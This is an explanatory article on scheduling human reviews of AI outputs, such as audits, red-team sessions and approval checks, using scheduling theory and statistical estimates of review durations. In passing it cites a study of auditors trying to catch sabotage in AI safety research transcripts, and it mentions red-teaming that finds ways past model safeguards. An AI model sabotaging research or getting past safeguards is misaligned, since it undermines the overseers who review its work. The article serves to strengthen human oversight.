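# Scheduling human review of AI outputs when review times are uncertain and reviewers are shared

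## The planning problem and its vocabulary

Organisations that build or deploy AI systems employ people to check what those systems produce. A check may be an audit of research code that a model wrote, an attempt to provoke a chatbot into misbehaving (red-teaming), or a decision on whether an agent's proposed change may go live. Somebody has to decide which check comes first, assign a reviewer, and set aside time before anyone knows how long the check will take. Often the same few reviewers serve several projects.

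Suppose a team has two reviewers and two weeks left before it ships a model. Both reviewers have other duties, and each can spend about seven hours a week on reviewing, which gives the team 28 hours in total. The team's best guesses for the lengths of its six planned review sessions add up to 24 hours, leaving four hours to spare. But some sessions turn up issues that need follow-up, and if all six ran to the longest length the team considers plausible, they would take 41 hours.

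| Session | Nominal hours | Possible overrun (hours) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | +6 | 6 |
| C | 3 | +1 | 3 |
| D | 5 | +2 | 4 |
| E | 6 | +6 | 3 |
| F | 4 | +1 | 1 |

The nominal hours are the best guess of how long each session will take, and the possible overrun is the most time it could take beyond that. The weight is the penalty, in arbitrary units, for each hour that a session's completion is delayed, so delaying B by one hour is as bad as delaying F by six. Either reviewer can do any of the six sessions. B is the most awkward to schedule because it has the highest weight and could take anywhere from four to ten hours.

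Reviewer hours have become scarce because AI systems increase the work that needs checking much faster than organisations can train or hire reviewers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports that by the time developers were using autonomous coding agents, their coding activity had risen by 180% but their releases by only 30%. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that code reviews have also lengthened. For agents that carry out long chains of actions, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats human approval of every action as impossible and recommends human decisions at defined points instead.

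### Hours, dates, weights and skills

A *review session* is one block of human work on AI outputs, whether an audit, a red-team exercise or an approval check. Its *attention time* is the number of hours a reviewer spends on the review. Its *elapsed time* runs from the request to the finish, including all the waiting.

The gap between the two can be large. Meta (2022) tracks a close equivalent of each for its code reviews. "Time In Review" is how long a code change waits for a reviewer to act. In early 2021, it was a few hours at the median and as much as a day among the slowest quarter of changes. "Eyeball Time" is how long reviewers spend looking at the change. Meta monitored Eyeball Time while trying to shorten the wait, since a fall would suggest that reviewers had started to rubber-stamp changes. Time In Review still understates elapsed time because it leaves out the hours when the author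 is reworking the change.

Published figures for audits are mostly attention time, but a planner has to check the details to learn this. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a set of accounting tasks for testing AI agents, estimates how long human auditors need, excluding waiting for clients and outside confirmations, senior review, and the rework that follows it. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors had 90 active minutes, not counting time spent writing reports. The hours in the six-session table are also attention time. A planner who filled that column from ticket timestamps would book reviewers for time spent only waiting. Adding up attention time to set a finishing date would make the date too early, because the total leaves out the waiting.

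The *release time* of a session is the earliest moment at which it can start, for example Wednesday if the version of the model it concerns will not exist until then. (The term comes from scheduling theory and has nothing to do with releasing the model to the public.) *Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of time limit for finishing work, the *deadline* and the *due date*. A valid plan must meet every deadline, but it can miss a due date at a penalty. Teams are often vague about which they have. If company policy forbids shipping the model before all six reports are in, hour 14 of each reviewer's time is a deadline, but if managers would in practice ship without the last report, it is a due date.

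Weights are harder to define. Their meaning is clearest in content moderation, where a harmful post does damage roughly in proportion to the number of people who see it while it waits for review. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) defines the harm of waiting this way. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes existing moderation queues as ranking posts by predicted views, predicted severity and review time. An audit team has no view counts, so it will mostly have to set its weights by judgement. A weight also accounts only for delay, and a single number per session cannot express all the benefits of a review. In the model of *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026), a review can correct an error, give the specialist practice and supply feedback that improves the AI, and the review that helps most today may not be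 the one that best develops the workflow.

The two reviewers in the example are interchangeable, but real reviewers differ. The standard way to represent this in scheduling theory is to give each reviewer a separate speed for each session, with a speed of zero where that reviewer cannot do the work. These speeds can reflect several kinds of constraint. When Motl and Kordík (2020), in *Fast and exact audit scheduling optimization*, planned a year's work for an accounting firm's 71 auditors on 47 client engagements, they had to account for seniority levels, personal calendars, conflicts of interest and the fact that some auditors do not drive. Their program removed all 50 availability violations in an experienced scheduler's handmade plan, but it substituted one seniority level for another 41 times. They also treated the managers' estimates of task length as exact and the same for every auditor.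 That may be tolerable for a yearly financial audit, with last year's hours on file, but for a red-team exercise on a new model it is the weakest assumption in the set-up.

Textbook scheduling also assumes that each reviewer works on one session at a time, without interruption, and that a session's length does not depend on when it takes place or what came before it. The last assumption is roughly true of a machine tool but doubtful for a person on their third audit of the day.

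### Offline and online scheduling

If the team knows all six sessions today, it can draw up an *offline schedule*, a plan made in advance for a known list. Lenstra and Shmoys give (n + m − 1)! / (m − 1)! as the number of ways to divide n sessions among m reviewers and order each reviewer's share. Six sessions and two reviewers allow 5,040 schedules, which a computer can try in an instant. Twelve sessions and three reviewers allow about 44 billion, so researchers look for rules and shortcuts.

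*Online scheduling* means deciding which waiting item to review next without knowing what work will arrive later. Planners often use an *index rule*, where they score each waiting review and always do the highest-scoring one next. Many teams schedule both a fixed programme of audits before a launch and a stream of approval requests that nobody can list in advance.

### Three goals

A planner also has to say what makes one plan better than another. Three measures are usual.

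The *makespan* is the time at which the last review in the plan finishes. *Weighted completion time* is Σ wⱼCⱼ, the sum over all reviews of each review's weight wⱼ times its finishing time Cⱼ. *Lateness* is a review's finishing time minus its due date, Cⱼ − dⱼ, and planners usually try to minimize the largest lateness of any review.

To compare them on the six sessions, suppose that F, the session with the lowest weight, is needed for a board paper due at hour 4, and that the other five are due at hour 12. These due dates apply only to this comparison. Time is measured in hours of reviewing from the start of the plan, and every session takes exactly its nominal hours.

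| Plan | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Makespan | Weighted completion time | Largest lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, E | C, D, F | 12 | 133 | 8 |
| 2 | A, C, E | B, D, F | 13 | 129 | 9 |
| 3 | A, B, E | F, C, D | 12 | 153 | 0 |

Plan 2 has the smallest weighted completion time of all 5,040 possibilities. Its sum is 4×2 + 3×5 + 3×11 for the first reviewer and 6×4 + 4×9 + 1×13 for the second. It starts A and B at once, one with each reviewer, but finishes an hour later than plan 1. Plan 1 has the smallest possible makespan, since two people need at least 12 hours to do 24 hours of work, but B has to wait for A. Plan 3 is plan 1 with F moved to the front. Nothing is late, but C and D each finish four hours later than in plan 1, and the weighted completion time rises by 20.

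Plans 1 and 3 have the same makespan, a measure that ignores the order in which a reviewer works through a given share. If both reviewers work through their shares of plan 1 in reverse (E, B, A and F, D, C), the makespan is still 12, but the weighted completion time rises to 202. That order is acceptable to a team that cares only about the ship date, but not to one whose findings go to engineers who need time to fix things. An audit reported at hour 2 leaves those engineers ten more hours than one reported at hour 12.

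The conflict between makespan and weighted completion time is limited. Aslam, Rasala and colleagues, in *Improved Bicriteria Existence Theorems for Scheduling*, proved that a very broad class of scheduling problems always has a plan within a factor of 1.806 of the best possible on both measures at once. They follow the plan with the best weighted completion time up to a cut-off, then do the remaining work in the order that finishes soonest. Earlier researchers had put the cut-off at the smallest possible makespan, which at worst doubles either measure, and Aslam and colleagues improved the factor by choosing a better cut-off. The factor is a worst case, and among the six sessions the best plan for makespan has a weighted completion time only 3% above the best. The theorem does not cover due dates, which can require a larger increase. Getting F to the board on time raises weighted completion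 time by 19%.

### Overruns and capacity

All three plans are *nominal plans*, made as if every review took exactly its estimated time. If B takes the full ten hours and nobody moves work between the reviewers, plans 1 and 3 finish at hour 18 and plan 2 at hour 19, past the fourteen hours each reviewer has.

The *uncertainty set* is the collection of possible review durations that the plan must withstand. The most cautious set includes the case where all six reviews overrun fully, which would take 41 hours, more than the team has. A *budget of uncertainty*, written Γ, is the largest number of reviews that the planner assumes could overrun fully. With Γ = 1, the plan must withstand any single full overrun. With Γ = 2, it must withstand any pair, including B and E, which together add twelve hours.

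*Utilisation* is the share of reviewers' available time that incoming work requires. Here it is 24 hours out of 28, or 86%, and a full overrun of B and E would push it to 129%. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that when an organisation must review AI outputs, the number of outputs times the hours each review needs at a given depth cannot exceed the reviewer hours available at that depth. Beyond this limit, some outputs get no review or each gets a more superficial one. The limit applies to total hours over a whole period, so staying within it does not guarantee that the right review happens in time.

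### Where the evidence comes from

Very little published research directly addresses how to schedule AI audits or red-team sessions. Research on human oversight in general has a related gap. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) call existing work on overseeing agents largely conceptual. Their own study consists of interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at one company.

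The closest study is probably *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), which models several AI agents that share one person. An agent that lacks information can search for it, ask the person, or work on other parts of its task. Each unfinished task adds its weight to a total penalty every period. The paper proves that no policy that looks at each task separately is optimal, because the best question to answer first depends on all the others waiting. Its proposed method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. The method's total penalty was on average within 0.07% of the minimum in 864 synthetic cases of three or four tasks, and 18% to 31% lower than under three common rules for when to ask.

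This model is hard to apply to audits because every answer in it takes exactly one period. It has no sessions like B, which might take four hours or ten. The uncertain parts are whether the person is available and whether the agent's own search succeeds.

Other recent papers each address one part of the problem. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) works out where to place a fixed number of human checks within one AI task. In *Queue & AI* (2026), each extra minute spent on one AI output delays everything behind it, and reviewers check more selectively as the queue grows. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing whether staff still understand their AI-assisted research. It sets a budget for the number of audits in a period and limits the time any one unit must give to them. Such a budget could run out quickly, since if 5%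 of audits would reveal a failure, an organisation needs 45 audits for a 90% chance of finding at least one. The proposal does not specify who should do these audits or in what order.

Most of the usable methods and measurements therefore come from neighbouring fields, none of which is a perfect match. Scheduling theory supplies proofs, but many assume that durations are known. Content moderators work with live queues and uncertain harms, though their items are far smaller than an audit. Code review has good logs of waiting and attention. Research on supervising drones and other robots covers a single operator shared by many machines, usually for short interventions. Accounting firms schedule scarce specialists around calendars and conflicts of interest, as AI auditors must. Hospitals may be the nearest match on overruns, since they book operating rooms before knowing how long an operation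 will take. But a hospital can look up how long its last few hundred hip replacements took, while a team about to red-team a new kind of model has no such record.

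## Estimating how long a review will take

The team in the example has a best guess and an upper limit for the length of each of its six sessions. How to estimate these depends on what ends a session. In a *fixed-work* review, the reviewer must get through everything, such as every step in an agent's log, and nobody knows beforehand how long that will take. In a *time-boxed* session, the reviewer stops after a time set by the team, so the planner knows the duration but not what the reviewer will find. Much red-teaming is time-boxed because there is always another prompt to try.

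A planner choosing the length of a time box would like to know how many more defects reviewers find when given more time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) includes a small test of this, though its reviewer was an AI model checking AI-written drafts, and people may behave differently. With 25 defective drafts at each budget, the model caught none of them with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. The first lookup helped by far the most, and each later one added eight or nine percentage points on average.

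In *Operator Choice Modeling for Collaborative UAV Visual Search Tasks*, Bertuccelli and Cummings tested a time limit on 36 people, who each supervised six simulated drones and searched aerial images for targets. In one condition, the software took an image away after 25 seconds and returned it to the queue. Participants in this condition located the target correctly in 78% of their decisions, compared with 73% when they had to finish each image in one go. But they did not find more of the available targets overall (51% compared with 55%, a difference that was not statistically significant).

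A time box also leaves some uncertainty in the schedule, because findings create more work. *Effective Technical Reviews* (2024) advises planners to always allow time in deadlines for follow-up questions or rework. If a two-hour red-team exercise uncovers a way past a model's safeguards, somebody has to do the fixed work of reproducing it and working out how far it extends. It is safer to list the exercise and its follow-up separately, with an uncertain duration only for the follow-up.

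### Measured attention times

Experts take roughly a quarter to half an hour to review one AI transcript. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts went through 289 logs of AI agents working in teams and marked every step that contributed to a failure. Logs from a hand-designed system averaged 33 steps, and each log took each expert about 31 minutes. Logs from automatically assembled systems averaged 8 steps and took about 14 minutes. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) gives an approximate rate of 10 to 15 cases in a six-hour day, or 24 to 36 minutes each, for customer-service calls handled by AI. It also reports that long or error-filled conversations take more time.

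Smaller items take less time to review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours scoring 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI peer reviews, or about 9.5 minutes per criticism. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) reports medians of three to four minutes for checking a 15-second AI-generated advertisement. For content moderators, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites a rate of 600 to 800 items a day, which is 36 to 48 seconds each over an eight-hour shift. Individual review times can vary a lot around such averages. At Facebook, according to *QUEST* (2021), a moderation job could take a few seconds or many minutes.

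Surveys of code review mostly measure hours per week. The 100 respondents to *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) reported a median of about three hours, and *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites 6.4 hours from a study ten years older. These totals help with staffing but do not show how long one review takes. The 2023 paper reports no knowledge of any organisation that formally sets aside a specific amount of time for code review.

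### The lognormal distribution

A planner needs the spread of durations as well as the average. *Choice Modeling of Relook Tasks for UAV Search Missions*, by Bertuccelli, Pellegrino and Cummings, reports that the time people took to search a drone image fitted a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. The times bunch at the short end and have a long tail of slow cases. This shape is plausible for reviews because many causes of delay lengthen a review by a percentage. An unfamiliar file format might make any review 30% longer, which adds minutes to a short review and hours to a long one.

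The median m and the standard deviation σ of the logarithm of review time define the distribution. The mean is m × exp(σ²/2), and the 90th percentile is m × exp(1.28σ).

If sessions have a median of 4 hours and σ = 0.6, about two-thirds of them take between 2.2 and 7.3 hours. The mean is 4 × exp(0.18), or about 4.8 hours, because slow sessions raise it. The 90th percentile is 4 × exp(0.77), or about 8.6 hours. Five sessions need about 24 hours on average, but a planner who adds up five medians will reserve only 20. If the sessions vary independently, they will overrun that total about two-thirds of the time.

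The same error could affect the six-session example. Suppose the nominal hours are medians and each session has a 5% chance of exceeding its longest plausible length. The expected total then rises from 24 hours to about 25.5, and utilisation from 86% to 91%, with B and E accounting for most of the increase. Means are the right figures for adding up a workload, but a plan that just fits on average will still often run late. *Scenario-based robust scheduling for collaborative human-UAV visual search tasks*, by Bertuccelli and Cummings, reports simulations in which drone-search plans built from mean times broke the mission's time limit in 16.8% of runs.

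A spread of 0.6 seems realistic, though the drone searches varied more. Their log-scale variance was 0.6, which makes σ about 0.77, and their median was 22 seconds, their mean 30 and their 90th percentile 60. *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training* reports a median of 86 seconds per scan for one group of readers, with the middle half of times between 60 and 127 seconds. Another group had a median of 115 seconds, with the middle half between 76 and 173. If these times are lognormal, σ is 0.56 for the first group and 0.61 for the second.

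The middle of the breast scan data is also consistent with a lognormal distribution, in which the median is the square root of the product of the lower and upper quartiles. This formula gives 87 and 115 seconds, almost exactly the recorded medians. The far tail fits less well. Seven of the 9,250 records exceeded 1,000 seconds, where the lognormal would predict fewer than two. One of them was 10,003 seconds, nearly three hours, perhaps because the reader had left the scan open.

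For other readings, the spread of times differs more from person to person. *Enhanced pneumothorax visualization in ICU patients using portable chest radiography* lists means and standard deviations for five readers of chest X-rays, which imply σ values from 0.45 to 1.0 if the times are lognormal. *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)* seems to be only weak evidence against a skewed distribution. Its reading times passed a test for normality, but the test seems to have covered 21 readers' totals for 40 cases each. Totals of many cases are closer to normal than single-case times, and a sample of 21 would rarely reveal a moderate skew.

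All of these reviews lasted seconds or minutes, so applying σ = 0.6 to an audit of several hours is an assumption. A team should replace 0.6 with its own figure once it has recorded enough sessions.

### Building an estimate from past sessions

Before collecting any times, a team has to decide what counts as review time. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports 1.04 minutes per record for one person screening 1,131 research records and 1.44 minutes for a team. The single reviewer's figure leaves out breaks, and the team's leaves out about three hours of meetings and calibration. Both omissions are reasonable for measuring attention, but the schedule has to include that time.

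Logs also need cleaning, which can introduce new errors. In *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, 7.5% of reading times were missing or unreliable. *Time Is Money* (Sexauer and Bestler, 2022) calculated dictation times from the timestamps of 108,310 scans and removed about 2% as outliers, using a method that assumes the times follow a bell curve. If the true distribution has a long tail, such a method can discard real slow cases, which are the ones that disrupt schedules. Where possible, teams should check what happened in each very long session before deleting it.

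The next step is to group similar sessions, most obviously by the kind of output and the kind of check. The reviewer often matters as much. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance*, four radiologists working independently averaged between 7.0 and 12.4 minutes per lung scan. Review times also change with experience. The breast-scan readers' median fell by 20 seconds in one group and 31 in the other between their first 55 scans and the next 70. Who wrote the code may matter too. The 239 developers in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) ranked running the code higher among their uses of review time when an AI had written it. These rankings show that the mix of work changed, but they don't measure whether reviews took longer.

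Faster reviews may also be worse. In Agarwaal and colleagues' study, one reviewer checked 60 advertisements with the AI's findings hidden. The reviewer's median time fell from 4.4 minutes for the first 20 to 1.5 minutes for the last 20, and the share of scenes they marked as showing the product wrongly fell from 25% to 12%. When they had reviewed the same advertisements with the findings visible, they marked about as many scenes at the end as at the start. Scheduling 1.5 minutes per advertisement would therefore allow only enough time for the less careful reviews.

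Within a group, log length is a natural predictor of review time. A straight line through the two averages from In and colleagues gives about 8.6 minutes per log plus 0.68 minutes per step, or about 22 minutes for a 20-step log. The fixed 8.6 minutes might be the time an expert needs to understand the task. A curve through the same two points, in which each doubling of length adds 48% to the time, gives 23 minutes for 20 steps. For a 100-step log, however, the line gives 77 minutes and the curve 58. Two averages are too few to tell which is better, especially as the short and long logs came from different systems. A team whose agents produce ever longer transcripts will be relying on this kind of extrapolation.

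Length also doesn't fully reflect how hard a review is. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), people tracing failures in agent logs had to open the websites an agent had visited to learn whether the information was missing there or the agent had overlooked it. The number of outside sources to check might predict their time better than the number of steps.

#### When there are few past sessions

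Suppose a team has audited a new type of agent only twice, taking 7 and 9 hours, while its other audits have a median of 4 hours. Two sessions are too few to trust alone, but ignoring them would be wasteful. The usual compromise is to average the new group with the old ones on the log scale, giving the new group more weight as its sessions accumulate:

log(estimate) = (n × new average + k × old average) / (n + k)

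Here n is the number of new sessions, and both averages are of logarithms. The constant k is the variance between sessions within a group divided by the variance between groups. If the log-scale spread is 0.6 within groups and 0.3 between them, k is 0.36/0.09 = 4. The two new audits then make up a third of the estimate and the old ones two-thirds, which gives a median of about 5 hours. Allowing for uncertainty in this estimate widens the spread for the next audit from 0.60 to 0.65 and puts the 90th percentile of that audit's time at about 11.5 hours.

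A team with no relevant sessions has to start from expert guesses. Kwee, Amasha and Kwee (2024), in *Reading Times of Common Musculoskeletal MRI Examinations*, asked 144 radiologists how long a shoulder scan takes to read and report. The median answer was 10 minutes, but a quarter said 6 or less and a quarter said 14 or more. Some of that disagreement must come from real differences in working speed, but it is still large for a routine task, which is a good reason to ask several people about an unfamiliar one.

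#### When reviewers stop before the end

Some fixed-work reviews never finish, because the reviewer gives up or the launch date arrives. Statisticians call such a duration *censored* because the team knows only that the review would have taken longer than the time spent. Suppose four audits took 2, 3, 4 and 5 hours, and the team stopped two more at 6 hours with work remaining. With σ fixed at 0.6, the estimated mean is 4.0 hours if the team leaves out the unfinished audits and 4.8 hours if it counts them as finished at 6 hours.

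Both figures are too low. The correct method is to choose the median that makes the whole record most probable. Each finished audit contributes the probability density at its recorded duration, and each unfinished one contributes the probability that an audit lasts more than 6 hours. This gives an estimated mean of 5.5 hours.

This works only if all we can infer from a stopped session is that the review needed more time than it got. A limit that applies to every session meets this condition, but a reviewer's decision to give up usually does not. Under the 25-second limit in the drone experiment, images went back to the queue 428 times. The software returned them 274 times because time ran out, and participants gave up the other 154 times, mostly to escape difficult images, according to Bertuccelli and Cummings. Those 154 searches would probably have taken longer than others that had reached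 the same point, so the standard method would underestimate their length. It helps to record why each session ended.

#### Checking the estimates

If a team's estimate of the 90th percentile is correct, about one session in ten will run longer, and the team can check this against sessions it didn't use to make the estimate. Seven or more overruns in 30 sessions would be strong grounds for raising the estimate, since that many would occur only about 3% of the time if it were correct. Ten sessions are too few for this check, because even if the true overrun rate were 20%, twice the expected rate, the team would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing one overrun or none.

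A distribution that fits past review times well may not fit later ones. The lognormal fitted to the earlier drone searches has a mean of 30 seconds, but in the later experiment with the same simulator, participants who had to finish each image in one go averaged 21.8 seconds.

### When reviews overrun together

Review times are often correlated because the same cause affects several sessions. A new model may write longer answers than its predecessor, or the tool that displays transcripts may be faulty all week. The calculations for five sessions left this out by assuming that review times are independent.

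Tool changes suggest how large these effects can be. Median review time for the AI-generated advertisements was 4.1 minutes with the AI's findings on screen and 2.9 with them hidden, though the reviewers were not all the same people. In the chest X-ray study, the median rose from 14 to 19 seconds after the hospitals introduced an AI reading aid, and the increase remained after adjustment for radiologist and lesion type. Both are increases of around 40%, which would raise the average total for the five four-hour sessions from 24 hours to about 34.

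A simple model splits the variance of each session's log duration into a part shared by all sessions and a part specific to that session. The average total is 24 hours however the variance is split, but the bad cases take longer as the shared part grows.

| Share of variance common to all five sessions | Average total (hours) | 90th percentile of total (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 33 |
| Half | 24 | 39 |
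| All | 24 | 43 |

When session lengths vary independently, slow sessions tend to be offset by quick ones, so the total is fairly steady. Shared causes make sessions run slow together, so much less of the variation cancels out. Their effects are also hard to estimate, because forty audits of a single model provide only one observation of how much that model slows everybody down. To estimate them, a team needs records from several models and several versions of its tools, with the version noted beside each duration.

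Because sessions are linked in this way, early results help predict how long later ones will take. If half the variance is shared and the first audit of a new model takes twice its median time, the best estimate for each remaining audit rises by about 41%, for example from a median of 4 hours to about 5.7.

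## Ordering a known list of reviews for one reviewer

Suppose one of the two reviewers leaves and the other has to do all six sessions alone. The work takes 24 hours in any order, but the weighted completion time depends on the order. There are 720 possible orders, and a simple rule gives the best one.

### Smith's rule

W. E. Smith published the rule in the 1950s, in a paper that Lenstra and Shmoys count among the first on scheduling theory. The planner divides each session's weight by its hours and puts the session with the highest ratio first. In the example, the ratios are 2 for A, 1.5 for B, 1 for C, 0.8 for D, 0.5 for E and 0.25 for F, so the rule gives the order A to F. The sessions finish at hours 2, 6, 9, 14, 20 and 24, and the weighted completion time is 4×2 + 6×6 + 3×9 + 4×14 + 3×20 + 1×24 = 211. The reverse order gives 376, the highest total of all 720 possible orders.

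The proof works by swapping neighbouring sessions. If session i comes directly before session j, swapping them doesn't change when any other session finishes, because i and j together take the same number of hours in either order. Session j finishes pᵢ hours earlier, which lowers the total by wⱼpᵢ, and session i finishes pⱼ hours later, which raises it by wᵢpⱼ. The swap therefore lowers the total overall whenever wⱼpᵢ is greater than wᵢpⱼ, that is, whenever j has the higher ratio of weight to hours. Any order that breaks Smith's rule has at least one such pair of neighbours, so it can't be the best. Repeating these swaps eventually sorts the whole list by ratio.

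Some reviewers already consider both parts of the ratio. For *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025), a researcher sat beside ten developers at one company during 34 code reviews. For many of these reviews, the developer first chose from a list based on urgency, size and the time available, though one developer usually took the oldest. In the six-session example, using only one part of the ratio gives a worse result, 234 with the shortest sessions first and 218 with the highest weights first.

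Smith's rule assumes that the reviewer will do every session. A launch check may instead stop at the first failed review, because one failure is enough to block the launch. If failures are independent, Lenstra and Shmoys minimize the average hours spent by dividing each review's hours by its chance of failing and starting with the lowest ratio. For example, a two-hour review with a 10% chance of failing has a ratio of 20, and a four-hour review with a 40% chance has a ratio of 10. Starting with the four-hour review takes 5.2 hours on average, compared with 5.6 for the other order.

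The rule also assumes that the list is complete. If new reviews kept arriving, a session like F could wait indefinitely while others with higher ratios went ahead of it.

### Ordering by expected duration

Rothkopf (1966), in *Scheduling with Random Service Times*, showed that some scheduling problems with random durations reduce to problems with known durations. Ordering sessions for one reviewer is such a problem if the reviewer finishes each session before starting the next. The planner can apply Smith's rule using each session's mean duration, without knowing anything else about the distribution.

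The average total depends on B's length only through its mean, because each extra hour on B adds the same amount. In the order A to F, an extra hour on B delays B and the four sessions after it. These five sessions have a combined weight of 17, so the hour adds 17 to the total. If B takes ten hours instead of four, the total rises by 6 × 17 = 102, from 211 to 313.

Suppose B takes 4 or 10 hours and E takes 6 or 12, each with probability one half, while the other sessions take their nominal hours. B's mean is now 7 hours, so its ratio falls to 6/7, or about 0.86. B therefore moves behind C, and the order becomes A, C, B, D, E, F. But the new order lowers the expected weighted completion time only from 274 to 271. Putting C before B raises the total by 6 if B takes 4 hours and lowers it by 12 if B takes 10.

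The order most likely to be best can be the wrong choice. If B had only a 40% chance of taking ten hours, the original order would be better 60% of the time, but C should still go first because the loss in the other cases is larger. Baker and Trietsch (2019), in *Research Notes for Chapter 6*, warn that choosing the order that is best most often can favour plans that do badly on average and vary widely. They recommend ordering by means instead.

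Ordering the reviews may not require accurate estimates of the means. If session lengths are lognormal with the same σ for every session, each mean is the same multiple of its median, so ordering by medians gives the same order as ordering by means. The two orders can differ only when some sessions are more uncertain than others. Similarly, a faulty transcript viewer that makes every audit 40% longer changes the finishing times but not the best order.

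Errors that vary between sessions can do more harm. Ayalon and Cohen (2026) show in *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* that if each session takes between 1 and α times its estimate, ordering by the estimates can make the total weighted completion time up to √α times that of the best order with hindsight. In the worst case, sessions with equal estimated ratios split into two groups, and the group that takes α times as long as expected goes first. No rule that always gives the same order for the same estimates can guarantee a smaller loss for one reviewer, even if it uses the value of α.

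For the six sessions, α is 2.5 because B could take ten hours instead of four, so the loss could be as high as 58%. It may be much smaller. If only B overruns, the order A to F gives 313, about 8% more than the 291 that a planner with hindsight could achieve.

Ordering by expected duration is the best policy, even if the reviewer can reorder the remaining sessions after each one, as long as session lengths are independent. When they aren't, auditing an unfamiliar agent early may be worthwhile just to learn how long the rest will take. *Asymptotic optimality of SEPT in Bayesian scheduling* covers such a case. With equal weights, doing the session with the shortest expected length first is no longer always optimal, but it is at most 25% worse than the best policy. According to *Via a New LP Relaxation* (2026), ordering by expected duration can also be suboptimal on two or more machines, which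 here correspond to reviewers.

### Setting a session aside

A reviewer who can pause an audit and return to it later can sometimes do better than one who must finish each audit before starting the next. Suppose an audit takes 4 hours if the agent's logs are complete and 20 hours if the reviewer has to reconstruct what happened, and the two are equally likely. If the audit isn't finished after 4 hours, the reviewer knows it needs another 16 and can decide whether to continue or switch to a different one.

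The *Gittins index* gives each session a score that allows for this choice. For a session with weight w, it is

w × the largest value, over all t, of (chance of finishing within t more hours) / (expected hours spent, stopping at t if unfinished)

*Optimal Scheduling and Exact Response Time Analysis for Multistage Jobs* (2018) describes the index without weights as the highest rate at which a job can produce completions. A session's index doesn't depend on which other sessions are waiting. The reviewer always works on the session with the highest index, updating its index as time passes. *Robust Gittins for Stochastic Scheduling* (2025) describes this policy as optimal for minimising expected total completion time when every job counts equally.

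If the audit has weight 6, planning to stop at hour 4 gives 6 × 0.5/4 = 0.75, and planning to continue to the end gives 6 × 1/12 = 0.5. The index at the start is the larger value, 0.75. If the audit is unfinished after four hours, it will certainly take 16 more, and the index falls to 6/16 = 0.375.

Now add another review with weight 3 that always takes five hours, so its index is 0.6. If the reviewer can't set an unfinished review aside, the five-hour review should go first, because the audit's ratio of weight to expected hours is only 0.5. The expected weighted completion time is then 117, compared with 123 if the audit goes first. Under the Gittins policy, the reviewer starts with the audit and switches to the five-hour review at hour 4 if the audit is unfinished. This reduces the expected weighted completion time to 114.

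Session B is also uncertain, but if it has run for four hours without finishing, only six hours remain and its index has risen from 0.86 to 1, so there is no reason to stop. Lenstra and Shmoys prove that setting sessions aside never helps on one machine if, for every session, the chance of finishing in the next moment keeps rising as work continues. Setting them aside can help when that chance falls, because the longer a session has run, the more work is likely to remain.

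For lognormal durations, the chance that an unfinished session ends in the next moment rises at first and then falls. With a median of four hours and σ = 0.6, it peaks at around hour six and then declines slowly. The index stays above its starting value until about hour 28, which fewer than one session in a thousand would reach, so a reviewer who started a session because it had the highest index should almost always finish it. With σ = 1, the highest value among the chest X-ray readers, the index is back at its starting value by about hour seven, when 29% of sessions would still be unfinished.

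The Gittins index also needs more information than Smith's rule. *SEH* (2021) notes that planners may not know the full distribution of durations and that computing the index takes considerable effort. The computation should be manageable for a dozen audits, but a team with records of only two similar sessions can't estimate the distribution well. *The Gittins Policy in the M/G/1 Queue* (2021) reviews proofs for a single server with random arrivals. It describes unknown durations as only slightly harder to handle mathematically than known ones when jobs must run to the end, but much harder when the server can interrupt them.

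### What switching costs a reviewer

These proofs assume that a reviewer can resume a session exactly where they left off, which people usually can't do. The developers in *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026) had to rebuild their understanding of a task after meetings, interruptions and overnight breaks. One found interruptions especially disruptive while still working out what a change involved, but another said they weren't necessarily a problem once it was clear how to finish.

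*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes for fixing bugs and 30 to 60 minutes for architecture and security tasks. It also cites a study of 17 developers and 4,910 tasks in which self-chosen interruptions could be more disruptive than external ones. Audits are probably more like security tasks than bug fixes, but neither range comes from people reviewing AI outputs.

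Losing this much time can cancel the benefit of setting work aside. In the example with the audit and the five-hour review, the Gittins policy saved 3 on average. If the reviewer needs an extra half-hour to get back into the audit, the saving falls to 1.5, and with an extra hour it disappears. If the reviewer has to start the audit over, the expected total rises to 126, compared with 117 from never switching. The policy also tends to interrupt an audit just after it turns out to be difficult, when the reviewer's understanding may be most fragile. Good notes should help, but they take time to write.

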